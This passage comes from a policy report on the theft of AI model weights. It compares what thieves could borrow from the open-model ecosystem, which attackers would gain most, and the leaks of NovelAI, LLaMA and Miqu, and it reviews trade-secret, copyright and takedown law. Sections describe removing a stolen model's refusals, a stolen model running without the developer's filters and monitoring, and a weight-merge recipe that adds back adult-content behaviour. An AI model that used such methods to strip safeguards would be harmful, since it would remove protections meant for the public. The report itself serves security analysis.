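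The last five could be much harder for a thief. The developers of those models had published their architectures, and many of the designs were similar. Raschka points out in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* that Kimi K2.5 has much the same architecture as Kimi K2, itself a scaled-up version of DeepSeek V3. Software that runs one of these models needs few changes to run the next. Outsiders don't know how closely the leading closed models follow the same designs. A closed model with unfamiliar kinds of layer would need new code, and public runtimes would be less help.

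Open developers can avoid this problem by working with outside programmers and chipmakers to prepare the software before release, but a secret thief can't ask them for help. In August 2026 Alibaba released a model with a new method of attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. The server runtime SGLang supported the model the same day because its programmers had worked with Alibaba and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, according to LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

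A thief might also take the developer's own code for running the model and the architecture description, which RAND thought harder to protect than the weights. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), treats a developer's techniques, including its methods for running models efficiently, as separate assets scattered across code, documents and employees' memories. A thief could therefore get the weights and miss many of these techniques, though the report notes that the weights can reveal some of them.

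Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also write that a frontier model's weights give an adversary "immediate, deployable capability". That may be true of an organisation that already runs large models, but it is too strong for most others. Moonshot published everything needed to run Kimi K3, and one volunteer's first compressed copy still could not have run on any machine.

Compression methods and fine-tuning libraries carry over more easily once a runtime can load the stolen model, because they apply the same arithmetic to any set of weights, but the results may differ between models. The 1.125-bit format that works for Bonsai-27B made Kimi K3 useless, and a paper in Miller and colleagues' sample found that extreme compression badly damaged Llama 3. People who download an open model can look up which compressed copies work well, whereas a thief would have to find out by trial and error.

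### Code for the developer's chips

Developers also write software for particular chips. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's processors and Google's TPUs, and each of these "requires specific optimizations", according to a company statement quoted by InfoQ (2025). A thief might copy this code along with the weights, but code for a Trainium chip is useless without one. The weights aren't tied to one kind of chip, so the loss would mainly be in speed and cost, which matter more to a thief with a few machines than to one with a data centre.

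### Agent software

Many people now use models as agents, which work through a task in many steps. An agent needs a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, selects the text it receives at each step and controls when it stops. A thief without the developer's harness could use a public one, but the evidence on how good those are is mixed.

*How good is your harness?*, a statistical study of scores on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0, found that choosing the best harness improved results about as much as choosing the best model, and that some harnesses work better with particular models. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found smaller differences in success. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. The share of tasks a given model completed differed by no more than eight percentage points between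 harnesses, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times.

These results are compatible if the first study included some poor harnesses and the second compared three decent ones. A third comparison suggests that the developer's harness has only a small advantage. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Moonshot's harness and 85.0 in another used by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to msukhareva, who writes the newsletter AI Realist. Moonshot has published its harness, so anyone can use it.

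A thief with a good public harness would therefore probably lose a few points of performance, but could need much more computing. Suppose a task takes 100,000 tokens in an efficient harness and 4 million in a wasteful one. The rented machine that ran a 2-bit copy of Kimi K3 read input at up to 330 tokens per second. At that speed, reading the tokens alone would take about five minutes in the first case and more than three hours in the second. None of these studies tested a closed model that its developer had trained to work with a private harness, and the loss could be larger for such a model.

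### Documentation, testing and fixes

General guides to running and fine-tuning models are public. Notes on a closed model's quirks are mostly kept inside the company that built it. A thief might get some of those notes, but would find it harder to get knowledge that employees never wrote down.

Outside testing is the part of the ecosystem that would be hardest for a secret thief to replace. Even developers struggle to find faults in the software around their models. In August and September 2025, several bugs made Claude's answers worse. One was in the software that prepares programs for TPUs, and it affected a smaller Claude model for almost two weeks. In the spring of 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained about its quality for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company blamed three changes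 to the product and that the weights had not changed.

Anthropic had its own engineers and many customers to report problems. A small group with a stolen model would have far fewer users, and might mistake a fault in its software for a limit of the model. It would have any fixes in the code it took, but none the developer made later.

| Part of the ecosystem | What a thief could borrow | What a theft might also include | What would still be missing |
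|---|---|---|---|
| Runtimes | Code for hardware and common designs | The architecture and the developer's code | Help from the runtime's makers |
| Compression | Methods and programs | Compressed versions the developer uses | Outsiders' tests of which copies work |
| Fine-tuning | Libraries and published techniques | The developer's training code | Derivatives made by other people |
| Chip-specific code | Code for widely sold processors | Code for the developer's chips | The chips |
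| Agent software | Public harnesses | The developer's harness | Later improvements |
| Documentation | General guides and research | Internal notes | What employees never wrote down |
| Testing and fixes | Fixes to shared software | Past fixes to the developer's code | Reports from outside users |
| Hosting | Server software | Nothing further | Openly advertised services |

### Refusals and filters

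Most public methods for removing refusals were developed on open models. If they would work as well on a stolen frontier model, the thief could remove its refusals with almost no development of their own.

People have already modified many different models, which supports this. The collections described earlier include models from American, Chinese and French developers, so the methods don't depend on one company's way of training. Casper and colleagues hold that enough work can undo any model's refusal training, and they expect defences only to make that work more burdensome. There is some evidence from closed models too. In one paper from Miller and colleagues' sample, further training weakened the refusals of both Llama 2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. Casper and colleagues cite other work in which training through developers' fine-tuning services had the same effect.

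But GPT-3.5 Turbo is an early chatbot model, and developers have had time to build stronger defences since. The open models are also less varied than their number suggests, because many have related architectures and a large share of the modified ones are small. Even on open models the methods work imperfectly, and many modified copies still refuse some requests.

A developer can also defend a model by removing dangerous material from its training data. The model may then never learn that material, and if so, it can't supply it even after someone disables its refusals. According to Casper and colleagues, this has worked in some studies, particularly when researchers removed a whole scientific field from the data, but an attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. A thief with enough data and computing power could try to teach the model the missing material, but that takes much more work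 than making it more compliant.

A well-equipped thief could therefore probably weaken a stolen model's refusals eventually. No public test seems to have used the weights of a current closed frontier model, so it is unknown whether public methods would work as cheaply and completely on one as they do on a small open model.

A stolen model also runs without the developer's external filters, monitoring and account bans, so a stolen closed model could be less protected than an open model of similar ability. A closed developer can rely partly on its filters, while an open developer knows that users can switch filters off. For this reason, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the developer Z.ai recommend that open developers leave a wider safety margin before release (Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). No study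 seems to have compared the protection built into open and closed weights, so the size of any difference is unknown.

### States, companies and criminal groups

Public tools help some thieves more than others. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes comparing people who might misuse a model by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field in which they want to do harm, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Public tools mostly make up for a lack of technical skill, and they save time. They don't supply processors or the money to buy them, and they don't make a disorganised group better at keeping a secret.

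Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat RAND's earlier estimates of what different attackers could put into a single theft. The last column below shows how many H100 processors the same money would buy at the early-2025 price of $25,000 each.

| Kind of attacker | Staff and time | Budget | H100s for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual professional hacker | One person for several weeks | $10,000 | 0 |
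| Major criminal group | Ten people for several months | $1 million | 40 |
| Leading state-sponsored group | 100 people for a year | $10 million | 400 |
| Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 people for years | $1 billion | 40,000 |

These are upper limits on the resources for stealing a model, and running it would cost extra, but they give a sense of scale. Twenty H100s can hold Kimi K3's published weights, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators. The individual hacker could not buy even one H100. The criminal group would need another half a million dollars after the theft to buy twenty, plus money for servers and electricity. It could rent them instead, but would risk exposure. Its ten members also specialize in breaking into computers and may never have run a large model.

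A state agency has fewer of these problems. It can assign engineers to write any missing software, and it may already have a data centre. Public tools would save it some months of work, but it could manage without them.

RAND's scale has no separate category for a rival AI company, although it groups industrial spies with major criminal groups. Such a company would be better prepared than either to use the weights, because its staff run large models every day and it already has the machines. It would gain little from public tools that it doesn't already use. But it would have difficulty keeping the theft secret, because many employees might have to know where the model came from, and it could lose its reputation and business if the theft were discovered.

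The thieves who gain most from public tools are probably those with money for hardware but few specialists, such as a smaller state's agency or a rich criminal group. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that misuse of the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes so much computing and expertise. The argument applies more strongly to theft, since a secret thief has less help than someone who downloads an open model.

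A stolen model also loses its advantage over public models with time. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If a group spends six months getting a stolen model to work, much of that advantage may be gone. The delay matters less to a thief who wants one particular ability and can't get it elsewhere, because the copy keeps its abilities. Public tools help even a state, because they let it get the model working sooner.

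### How open releases lower a thief's costs

Many of the tools in this section exist because somebody published a model that researchers could try them on. Miller and colleagues give two examples based on GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI published in 2019. Stanford researchers used it in 2021 to develop prefix-tuning, a lightweight alternative to ordinary fine-tuning, and other papers have since cited their work more than 4,000 times. University researchers also used GPT-2 in developing the 2022 algorithm for handling long texts. Both methods also work on other models, and a thief could use them without contributing anything in return or telling anyone.

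Part of the benefit of public tools therefore also extends to stolen models. This narrows the gap between theft and release by making stolen models more useful, without making open ones safer. A theft today is more dangerous than the same theft would have been before 2023, when llama.cpp didn't exist and a thief would have had to write more of the software.

It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without open models. Companies with closed models also need efficient software and would have written much of it for themselves. But they would have had less reason to publish it, and universities would have had fewer large models to experiment on. So open releases probably had more effect on whether such tools were published than on whether they could be built.

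The same research can also help defenders. Miller and colleagues describe a team in Singapore that found layers in Llama 2 and Mistral models that were important for safety, and edited those layers so that the models better resisted prompts designed to get round their refusals. A closed developer could make similar edits, and a stolen copy of its model would include them. They would give some protection against a thief who only prompts the model, but much less against one who changes the weights.

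Help to thieves is usually a small consideration in deciding whether to release one new model, because the general tools have built up over many releases and withholding the next model would not remove them. A release adds more when the model has an unusual architecture, because programmers then write public code for types of layer that no runtime supported before. If a closed model uses similar layers, that code would shorten a thief's work on it. The closed model's developer can check for this by comparing its own design with the published one, but outsiders can't easily tell.

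## Three leaks that became public: NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

Public leaks can show how much of an ecosystem forms around weights that anyone can get but few people have permission to use. Between October 2022 and January 2024, an image model from NovelAI and language models from Meta and Mistral leaked.

### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories and making pictures with AI. In early October 2022 its owner, the American company Anlatan, launched a model for anime-style pictures. Anlatan had built it by training the open-weight model Stable Diffusion further on anime images. According to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023), hackers attacked NovelAI's server a few days later, on 6 October, and released the model and its training code. The files spread by torrent, a form of file sharing in which downloaders pass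 pieces to one another, so no single website has to host them. Anyone with a suitable graphics card could then use the model for free, while NovelAI charged subscribers $10 to $25 a month.

This looks like a clear case of stolen weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft, but they may have been considering only leading general-purpose models.

The stolen model worked with existing software because NovelAI had changed little of Stable Diffusion's design. NovelAI explained in a blog post that month that its model used the output of the second-to-last layer of the text encoder, the part that turns words into numbers, instead of the last layer. NovelAI had also trained the model on pictures of many shapes instead of cropping them all to squares. Users mainly had to change one text encoder setting. Many people already had the software and skills for this, since more than 200,000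 developers had downloaded Stable Diffusion by 17 October, according to its maker, Stability AI, as reported in *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2022).

Stable Diffusion WebUI, a free program by a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111, was a popular way to run such models. It let people without programming skills use them through a web page. After the leak, the developer added support for hypernetworks, small extra networks that steer a model towards a particular style. This let WebUI work with the leaked files, according to novelai.dev's *新闻* ("News"), part of a Chinese user guide. The developer added the support at most four days after the leak, because Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, was answering questions about it by 10 October.

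NovelAI's developers believed the new code must have come from the leak. AUTOMATIC1111 denied this and pointed to similar code that had been public since December 2021. In Drennan's transcript, *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*, Mostaque explains why he approved banning AUTOMATIC1111 from Stability AI's chat server, and mentions that NovelAI had itself copied some code, then withdrawn it and apologised. If AUTOMATIC1111's account is right, published techniques were enough to support the stolen model, and a secret thief could have used them just as well.

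Users then tried to match the official service. On 11 October WebUI gained a setting that brought its pictures closer to NovelAI's. By 9 November somebody had worked out what two of the service's buttons did. "Variation" fed a picture back into the model at a fixed strength with a new random seed each time, and "Enhance" enlarged the picture before running it through the model again. People using the leaked model also benefited from unrelated work. On 10 October, for example, users found that a new version of WebUI could run on a graphics card with only 4 gigabytes of memory.

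*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* uses the leak as a natural experiment, comparing the market for anime pictures with the markets for other styles, which the leaked model could not produce. This is a reasonable way to study the sudden arrival of cheap anime pictures, but it is less useful for isolating the effect of the leak, because NovelAI's paid service had opened only days earlier and would have affected the same market.

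### Merges of NovelAI's model

NovelAI's weights also became an ingredient in other people's models. The best-documented example is WarriorMama777's *OrangeMixs*, a collection of merged image models with published recipes. One recipe, from November 2023, combines three models weight by weight:

new weight = *A* + *m* × (*B* − *C*)

Here *A* comes from an anime model called VividOrangeMix, *B* from NovelAI's full model, and *C* from a version of NovelAI's model meant to avoid adult images. The difference *B* − *C* roughly captures what the full model learned from adult material, and the recipe adds a quarter of it (*m* = 0.25) in most parts of the network. If *A*, *B* and *C* are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, the new weight is 0.50 + 0.25 × (0.30 − 0.10), or 0.55. This takes no training and very little computing. The three models must have the same layout, and they do because they all descend from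 Stable Diffusion.

WarriorMama777 acknowledges that many of the merged models contain NovelAI's leaked weights. In the Hugging Face discussion *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, somebody asked another author whether their model contained the leak. The author replied that it might, but couldn't confirm it because they had forgotten which models went into the merge. A reliable count of models derived from the leak seems impossible when some of their makers don't know whether they used it.

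The most disputed case is Anything V3, a popular anime model. JosephusCheung, who made a rival version called *ACertainThing*, believed that Anything V3 was a merge of several models but did not name them. In a Hugging Face thread titled *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* ("suspected copyright infringement"), an anonymous user accused the model of containing the leak, and others dismissed the accusation as spam. The accuser quoted two complaints that Anlatan sent to Google in November 2022 about the distribution of NovelAI's leaked files. As quoted, the complaints don't mention Anything V3. The model may well descend from the leak, given when it appeared and how people were making anime models at the time, but this evidence doesn't prove it.

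NovelAI eventually released the weights of what it calls its oldest anime model itself, for research and personal use. This was apparently the stolen model or a close relative. The release had a Hugging Face page by 11 September 2024, when TheFresh (2024) proposed a small correction to the page in *Update README.md*. Mostaque claimed in 2022 that NovelAI was about a week from open-sourcing its improvements when the theft happened. He was probably talking about code, since NovelAI does not seem to have published the weights until much later.

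The authorised copy attracted little visible activity, with Hugging Face listing only three demonstration apps that used it. Most people who wanted the model had probably had it for well over a year, and better models had come out, so the low activity doesn't show that permission is worthless.

### LLaMA, March 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. Within about a week somebody posted the weights as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A Vice report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

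Members of 4chan soon claimed to have LLaMA running on their own machines. Most people had no suitable graphics processor, however, until llama.cpp appeared about a week after the leak. Willison (2023) recorded what happened next in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*:

| Date in March 2023 | Development |
|---|---|
| 11 | The 7-billion-parameter model runs on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, at 10 seconds per token |
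| 12 | A developer releases Dalai, which installs and starts LLaMA with two short commands |
| 13 | The model runs on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token |
| 14 | It runs on an older Pixel 5 at 1 second per token |

The model fits on the Raspberry Pi because it takes only 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. On the phones, a reply of 130 tokens would have taken 56 minutes on 13 March and about two minutes a day later. Meta's weights were the same on both days, so the speedup came from software and from how people set it up. Some of it may just have come from correcting a bad first attempt.

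People also got the larger versions running. Mondaq's *llama drama* mentions the 65-billion-parameter model running on a single Nvidia A100 processor and the 13-billion-parameter one on a MacBook Pro with 64 gigabytes of memory. The 65-billion-parameter model needs 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and an A100 has at most 80, so whoever ran it must have compressed it or kept part of it outside the A100's memory.

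### What depended on the LLaMA leak

Some of the early work on LLaMA would probably have happened without the leak. Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, on 13 March. Meta had offered the weights to academics like them. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, they held back Alpaca's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta.

Some people outside universities also had copies that hadn't come from the 4chan torrent. When The Verge asked the developer shawwn (2023) about downloading LLaMA from 4chan, shawwn replied that the copy had come from Facebook, though this doesn't establish that Meta had approved the download.

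Llama.cpp is harder to classify. It contains no weights, and a programmer with research access could have written it. But many of the people who tried it on phones and hobby computers would not have qualified for access, and a one-command installer like Dalai would have been of little use to a few approved laboratories. LLaMA probably could not have gained so many users so quickly without the leak, and those users gave programmers a reason to keep improving the software.

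The origin of later fine-tunes is often unclear too. For example, gpt4all is a version of LLaMA trained on 800,000 instruction examples generated with an OpenAI model, and its makers could have started from either an approved or a leaked copy.

*Runaway LLaMA* predicted that bad actors would use the leaked weights while conscientious researchers obeyed Meta's rules. The Stanford team fits the description of those researchers, but the prediction leaves out the many hobbyists who ignored the licence and had no harmful purpose. These hobbyists seem to have done much of the work on all three leaked models.

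The software soon became useful for other models. Willison noted at the time that by 31 March llama.cpp's founder, Georgi Gerganov, had added support for the openly licensed Cerebras-GPT to the code library that llama.cpp uses. In July Meta published Llama 2 for anyone who accepted its terms, so people outside the research programme had the leaked LLaMA without an authorised successor for less than five months. Most of the Llama derivatives on Hugging Face came later, so their number doesn't measure what the leak produced.

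### Miqu, January 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted miqu-1-70b, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on Hugging Face. Somebody linked to it on 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and people guessed that its name stood for "Mistral quantized".

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked Miqu. He described it as a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. The leaker didn't need to break into Mistral's servers, because Mistral had already given the customer a copy.

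Miqu ran on existing software because it had Llama 2's architecture, which llama.cpp already supported, and its files were in GGUF format. Users began testing it immediately. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model at the time, in most of these early tests, and beat every model except GPT-4 in one.

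The leaked copy was compressed, which made it easy to run but hard to modify, because most programs for fine-tuning and merging were built for 16-bit weights. Within days, a user named 152334H converted the compressed weights back to 16 bits. The conversion could not recover the detail lost in compression, but the result was good enough for others to build on. This suggests that a thief who could take only a compressed copy would still have a model worth fine-tuning.

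One of the models built on Miqu was wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*. Wolfram stacked the first 40 of Miqu's 80 layers, then layers 21 to 60, then the last 40. The result has 120 layers and 103 billion parameters, with the middle 40 layers appearing twice. Since this involved no training, the model can't have learned any new facts. Wolfram also made a 120-billion-parameter version and a merge of Miqu with another hobbyist model, lzlv.

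Two other users, mradermacher and LoneStriker, then compressed the 103-billion-parameter model again. LoneStriker's smallest copy uses 2.4 bits per weight and is about 31 gigabytes, compared with 206 gigabytes at 16 bits. Separate people had leaked, expanded, enlarged and recompressed the model, each starting from files the previous person had posted. People who remove refusals from models and people who compress the results divide their work in much the same way.

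Mistral did not ask Hugging Face to remove the model. Mensch commented on the model's page that the poster "might consider attribution". One of wolfram's versions was still on the site in August 2026, with 28 downloads in the previous month. Its page directed visitors to Mistral's newer official models.

### Code leaks in 2026

Two widely reported leaks in 2026 exposed source code. In March, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of code from Claude Code, its coding agent, because of a packaging error, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). CPO Magazine's *Taking Stock of the Anthropic Source Code Leak* reports that people copied the code widely on GitHub despite Anthropic's takedown requests. The leak did not let anyone run Claude, but someone who later stole Claude's weights could find at least an old version of Anthropic's agent harness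 online.

In the other leak, a hacker exposed source code and customer data from the music generator Suno, according to OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026), which doesn't mention weights. The NovelAI hack was more damaging in this respect, because the attackers released the model along with the code needed to train it.

### How the three leaks compare

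| | NovelAI | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the weights got out | Hackers broke into a server | Somebody posted a copy meant for researchers | A customer's employee posted a compressed copy |
| Time to first tool support | At most four days | About a week for ordinary computers | None; existing software could run it |
| Derivatives found | OrangeMixs merges; possibly Anything V3 | gpt4all; also Alpaca, which probably didn't need the leak | A 16-bit copy, merges of 103 and 120 billion parameters, and compressed copies |
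| Hosting | Torrent and file-sharing links; merges on Hugging Face | Torrent and reposts on other sites | Hugging Face from the first day |
| Closest public model | Stable Diffusion, which it was built on | Earlier open language models, with a broadly similar design | Llama 2, which it was built on |
| Later authorised release | An early anime model, by September 2024 | Llama 2, in July 2023 | None of this model; newer Mistral models |

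The derivatives row lists only examples, and nobody seems to have made a full count for any of the three. The examples still show that people will do substantial work on a public model without permission. In each case they had software running within about a week, and Miqu's 16-bit copy appeared within days.

The order in which tools arrived fits the idea that they arrive sooner when a model's design is familiar. Miqu needed no new software, and NovelAI's model needed a small addition. LLaMA took longest, although its design wasn't especially strange. Little software existed in early 2023 for running any large language model at home, so volunteers had to build it. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of a model's design from the effect of the tools available when it leaked.

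People also wanted all three models and could run them fairly easily. NovelAI's made anime pictures that people otherwise had to pay for, and some merges of it are only about 2 gigabytes. Miqu would be about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, still a small fraction of the size of the smallest copies of Kimi K3. There may have been other leaks that attracted no helpers and are now mostly forgotten. If so, these three make an ecosystem look more certain to form than it is.

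The owners' responses probably helped as well. Mistral was relaxed about its leak, and Meta soon released a better model openly. NovelAI was stricter at first. In a takedown notice, it asked GitHub to remove a project that linked to the leaked files, along with 23 copies of the project (Anlatan, 2022). None of the three cases shows what would happen if a large developer tried hard for years to suppress a leaked model and offered no open alternative.

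A leak of a current frontier model would differ from these three most in size and possibly in design. Even NovelAI's latest model, V5, is very different from the one that leaked. NovelAI's *Image Generation Models* describes V5 as completely original and says training took 268,000 processor-hours on Nvidia B200s. Mostaque said that Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours on the much slower A100. Programs written for Stable Diffusion probably couldn't run V5 without new code.

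For a large language model, Kimi K3 is a better guide than Miqu. The volunteers who compressed it so quickly had Moonshot's documentation and a stranger's server to test their work on. After a leak, people might have to work out the architecture from incomplete files, and few would have the hardware to check their work.

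## Legal exposure and stigma as limits on spread

People worked on the leaked NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu weights without permission, and no lawsuit over that work seems to have followed. The owner of stolen weights still has several legal tools, but how well they work depends on who holds the copy, what that person knew, and whether the file is still secret.

### US trade secret law

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, trade secret law protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't easily obtain it by proper means. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* concludes that the weights of frontier models "comfortably satisfy" this test.

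Two federal crimes could apply. Theft of trade secrets covers the thief and anyone who receives, buys or possesses a secret knowing it was stolen. Prosecutors must prove that the person meant the secret to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The maximum sentence is ten years. Economic espionage applies when the person intends or knows that the crime will benefit a foreign government or its agents, and carries up to fifteen years.

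For an organisation, the maximum fine for theft of trade secrets is $5 million or three times the secret's value to the organisation, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the organisation avoided. If a court valued GPT-4's weights at the $78 million training cost that RAND cited, the maximum would be $234 million.

Conspiracy is a crime under both sections, so an engineer who agrees to write a runtime for weights they know are stolen could face charges without holding a copy.

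In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets over confidential files about Google's AI supercomputers. This is the best-known recent prosecution over AI secrets, but it didn't involve model weights. Ding copied the files directly from Google, so the case also didn't test how a court would treat someone who received stolen files later.

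The owner can also sue, and a lower standard of knowledge applies. A recipient is liable if they had reason to know that somebody obtained the secret improperly, even if they didn't know it. A company that bought an unusually capable model cheaply from an unknown seller might be liable on this basis. The owner can recover its losses and the recipient's gains, plus up to twice that amount if the recipient acted wilfully and maliciously.

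In extraordinary cases, a court can order officers to seize the property holding a secret without warning the person who has it. The owner must show that a particular person has the secret and, as far as is reasonable, identify where it is. This could work against a thief with one known server, but not against thousands of unidentified people sharing a torrent.

### European and computer crime law

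The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets similar civil rules. Unauthorised copying of a file that contains a trade secret is unlawful, and so is acquiring or using the secret when a person ought to have known that it came from someone who was using or disclosing it unlawfully. The rules extend to goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret, so they might cover a derivative of a stolen model if a court accepted models as goods. Journalists and whistleblowers have some protection.

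Computer crime law mainly concerns how a person gained access. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people don't exceed their access by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. The hackers who broke into NovelAI's server would be a straightforward case. The law fits the Miqu leak poorly, because the leaker worked for a customer that already had a copy. It also doesn't cover someone who only downloads leaked weights afterwards, unless they helped with the intrusion.

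### When a secret becomes public

A public leak of model weights can destroy their trade secret protection, while a secret theft leaves it intact because the weights are still not generally known. The person responsible for the leak remains liable, but once the file is widely available, the owner has a much weaker claim against people who download it.

In the closest precedent, programmers in 1999 published DeCSS, which relied on a secret method for unscrambling DVD films, and many other people reposted it. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned an order against one of those people, Andrew Bunner, because the method had probably spread too widely to be secret by the time its owner asked for the order. The court added that an obscure or short-lived posting might not destroy a secret.

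An owner who acts within hours might therefore preserve some protection, and a large file size could help by slowing the spread. At 100 megabits per second, Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about 35 hours to download. Miqu, a far smaller model, would have spread much faster.

The European directive distinguishes between leakers and later recipients in a similar way. A court must lift a temporary order if the information stops being secret through no fault of the person under the order. Publishing the file therefore wouldn't release the leaker from such an order, but it could release a later recipient.

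### Copyright

Copyright would be more useful than trade secret law after a leak because it doesn't depend on secrecy. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide by the law firm Sidley Austin, says weights are unlikely to qualify in the United States, since training generates them and US copyright requires a human author. No American court had directly decided the question by mid-2026. The same guide says that human-written code can qualify, but a model's overall design probably can't. Developers' copyright in their code may also become less certain as AI writes more of it.

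The EU also has a separate right protecting databases, and Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* raises the possibility that it covers weights. But it may not, because the right protects investment in gathering or checking existing data, and training creates new numbers.

| Law | Whom it reaches | What they must know | After the file is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trade secret crimes | Thieves, recipients and conspirators | That the weights are stolen | Still covers the theft; doubtful for later downloaders |
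| US civil trade secret law | Anyone who acquires, uses or discloses the weights | Enough to have reason to know | Still covers the leaker; doubtful for later downloaders |
| EU trade secrets directive | Anyone who acquires, uses or discloses the weights | Enough that they ought to have known | Still covers the leaker; doubtful for later downloaders |
| Computer crime law | Intruders and their accomplices | That they lack authorisation | Unchanged |
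| Copyright | Anyone who makes copies | Nothing | Would still apply, if weights qualify |
| Contract | People who accepted the terms | What they agreed to | Still binds only those people |

An owner's legal position is weaker against the public after a leak, when copies are easy to find, than against a small group with a secret copy that is hard to find.

### Takedown notices

Owners have mostly responded to leaks with takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law. A website that promptly removes material after a valid notice avoids liability for its users' copyright infringement. The user can dispute the claim in a counter-notice, and the website can then restore the material after about two weeks unless the owner sues. Websites have little reason to check whether weights qualify for copyright before removing them, so a file can go offline for a while even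 if the claim is doubtful.

Trade secret law has no such procedure. Section 230, a US law, protects websites from many civil claims over what users post but makes an exception for intellectual property. When Congress created the federal civil claim for trade secret theft in 2016, it specified that the new law doesn't count as intellectual property law under other statutes. A host may therefore have a good defence if an owner sues it under the 2016 law over a user's upload, though that defence wouldn't cover a federal prosecution.

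NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, complained to several hosts in November 2022. Besides its two complaints to Google, it sent one to Hugging Face, dated 22 November and listed in the site's public *takedown-notices* collection, and another to GitHub, which GitHub (2022) recorded on 30 November. GitHub contacted the owners of at least some of the projects so that they could make changes before it disabled anything. The complaints could not remove the torrent, and merges containing NovelAI's weights stayed on Hugging Face.

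Meta also sent takedown notices. Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicised one of Meta's requests and cautioned users against uploading LLaMA's weights. On 20 March 2023 Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, shawwn's project for downloading the model. Meta had looked at a sample of the project's copies and believed that most or all of them infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

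Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* reports that the removed material was offline only briefly and that the user filed a counter-notice arguing that it didn't qualify for copyright. Under the DMCA procedure, its return would suggest that Meta chose not to sue. A lawsuit could have produced a ruling that weights have no copyright, which would have weakened every later notice. Even a win would have achieved little, because by then the torrent had been circulating for weeks.

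Meta itself took some of the blame for the leak. In *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, two senators criticised the company's vetting of researchers and its safeguards as apparently minimal. Such criticism encourages developers to guard their weights better, but it does not discourage people from using a leaked copy.

Miqu stayed on Hugging Face after it was posted there. In a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one user asked for its removal out of respect for Mistral's contributions to open models. Others replied that they would share it by torrent or upload it again, and one argued that Llama 2 would never have existed without the first LLaMA leak. No reply from Hugging Face's staff appears in the discussion. Mistral hadn't asked for removal, and the DMCA procedure depends on a complaint from the owner.

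Anthropic had a clearer copyright claim when it accidentally published the code of Claude Code in 2026, because the leaked files were software. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports that GitHub first applied Anthropic's takedown notice to a network of about 8,100 repositories. Anthropic then narrowed the notice to one repository and 96 copies. A large host can remove thousands of pages at once, including many whose removal the owner is not prepared to defend. Copies of the code remained widely available despite the takedowns.

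### The models that Civitai banned

A larger test of removal came in May 2025, when the image-model site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. Many users had made sexual images of women with these models, without the women's consent. Civitai acted under pressure from companies that process card payments.

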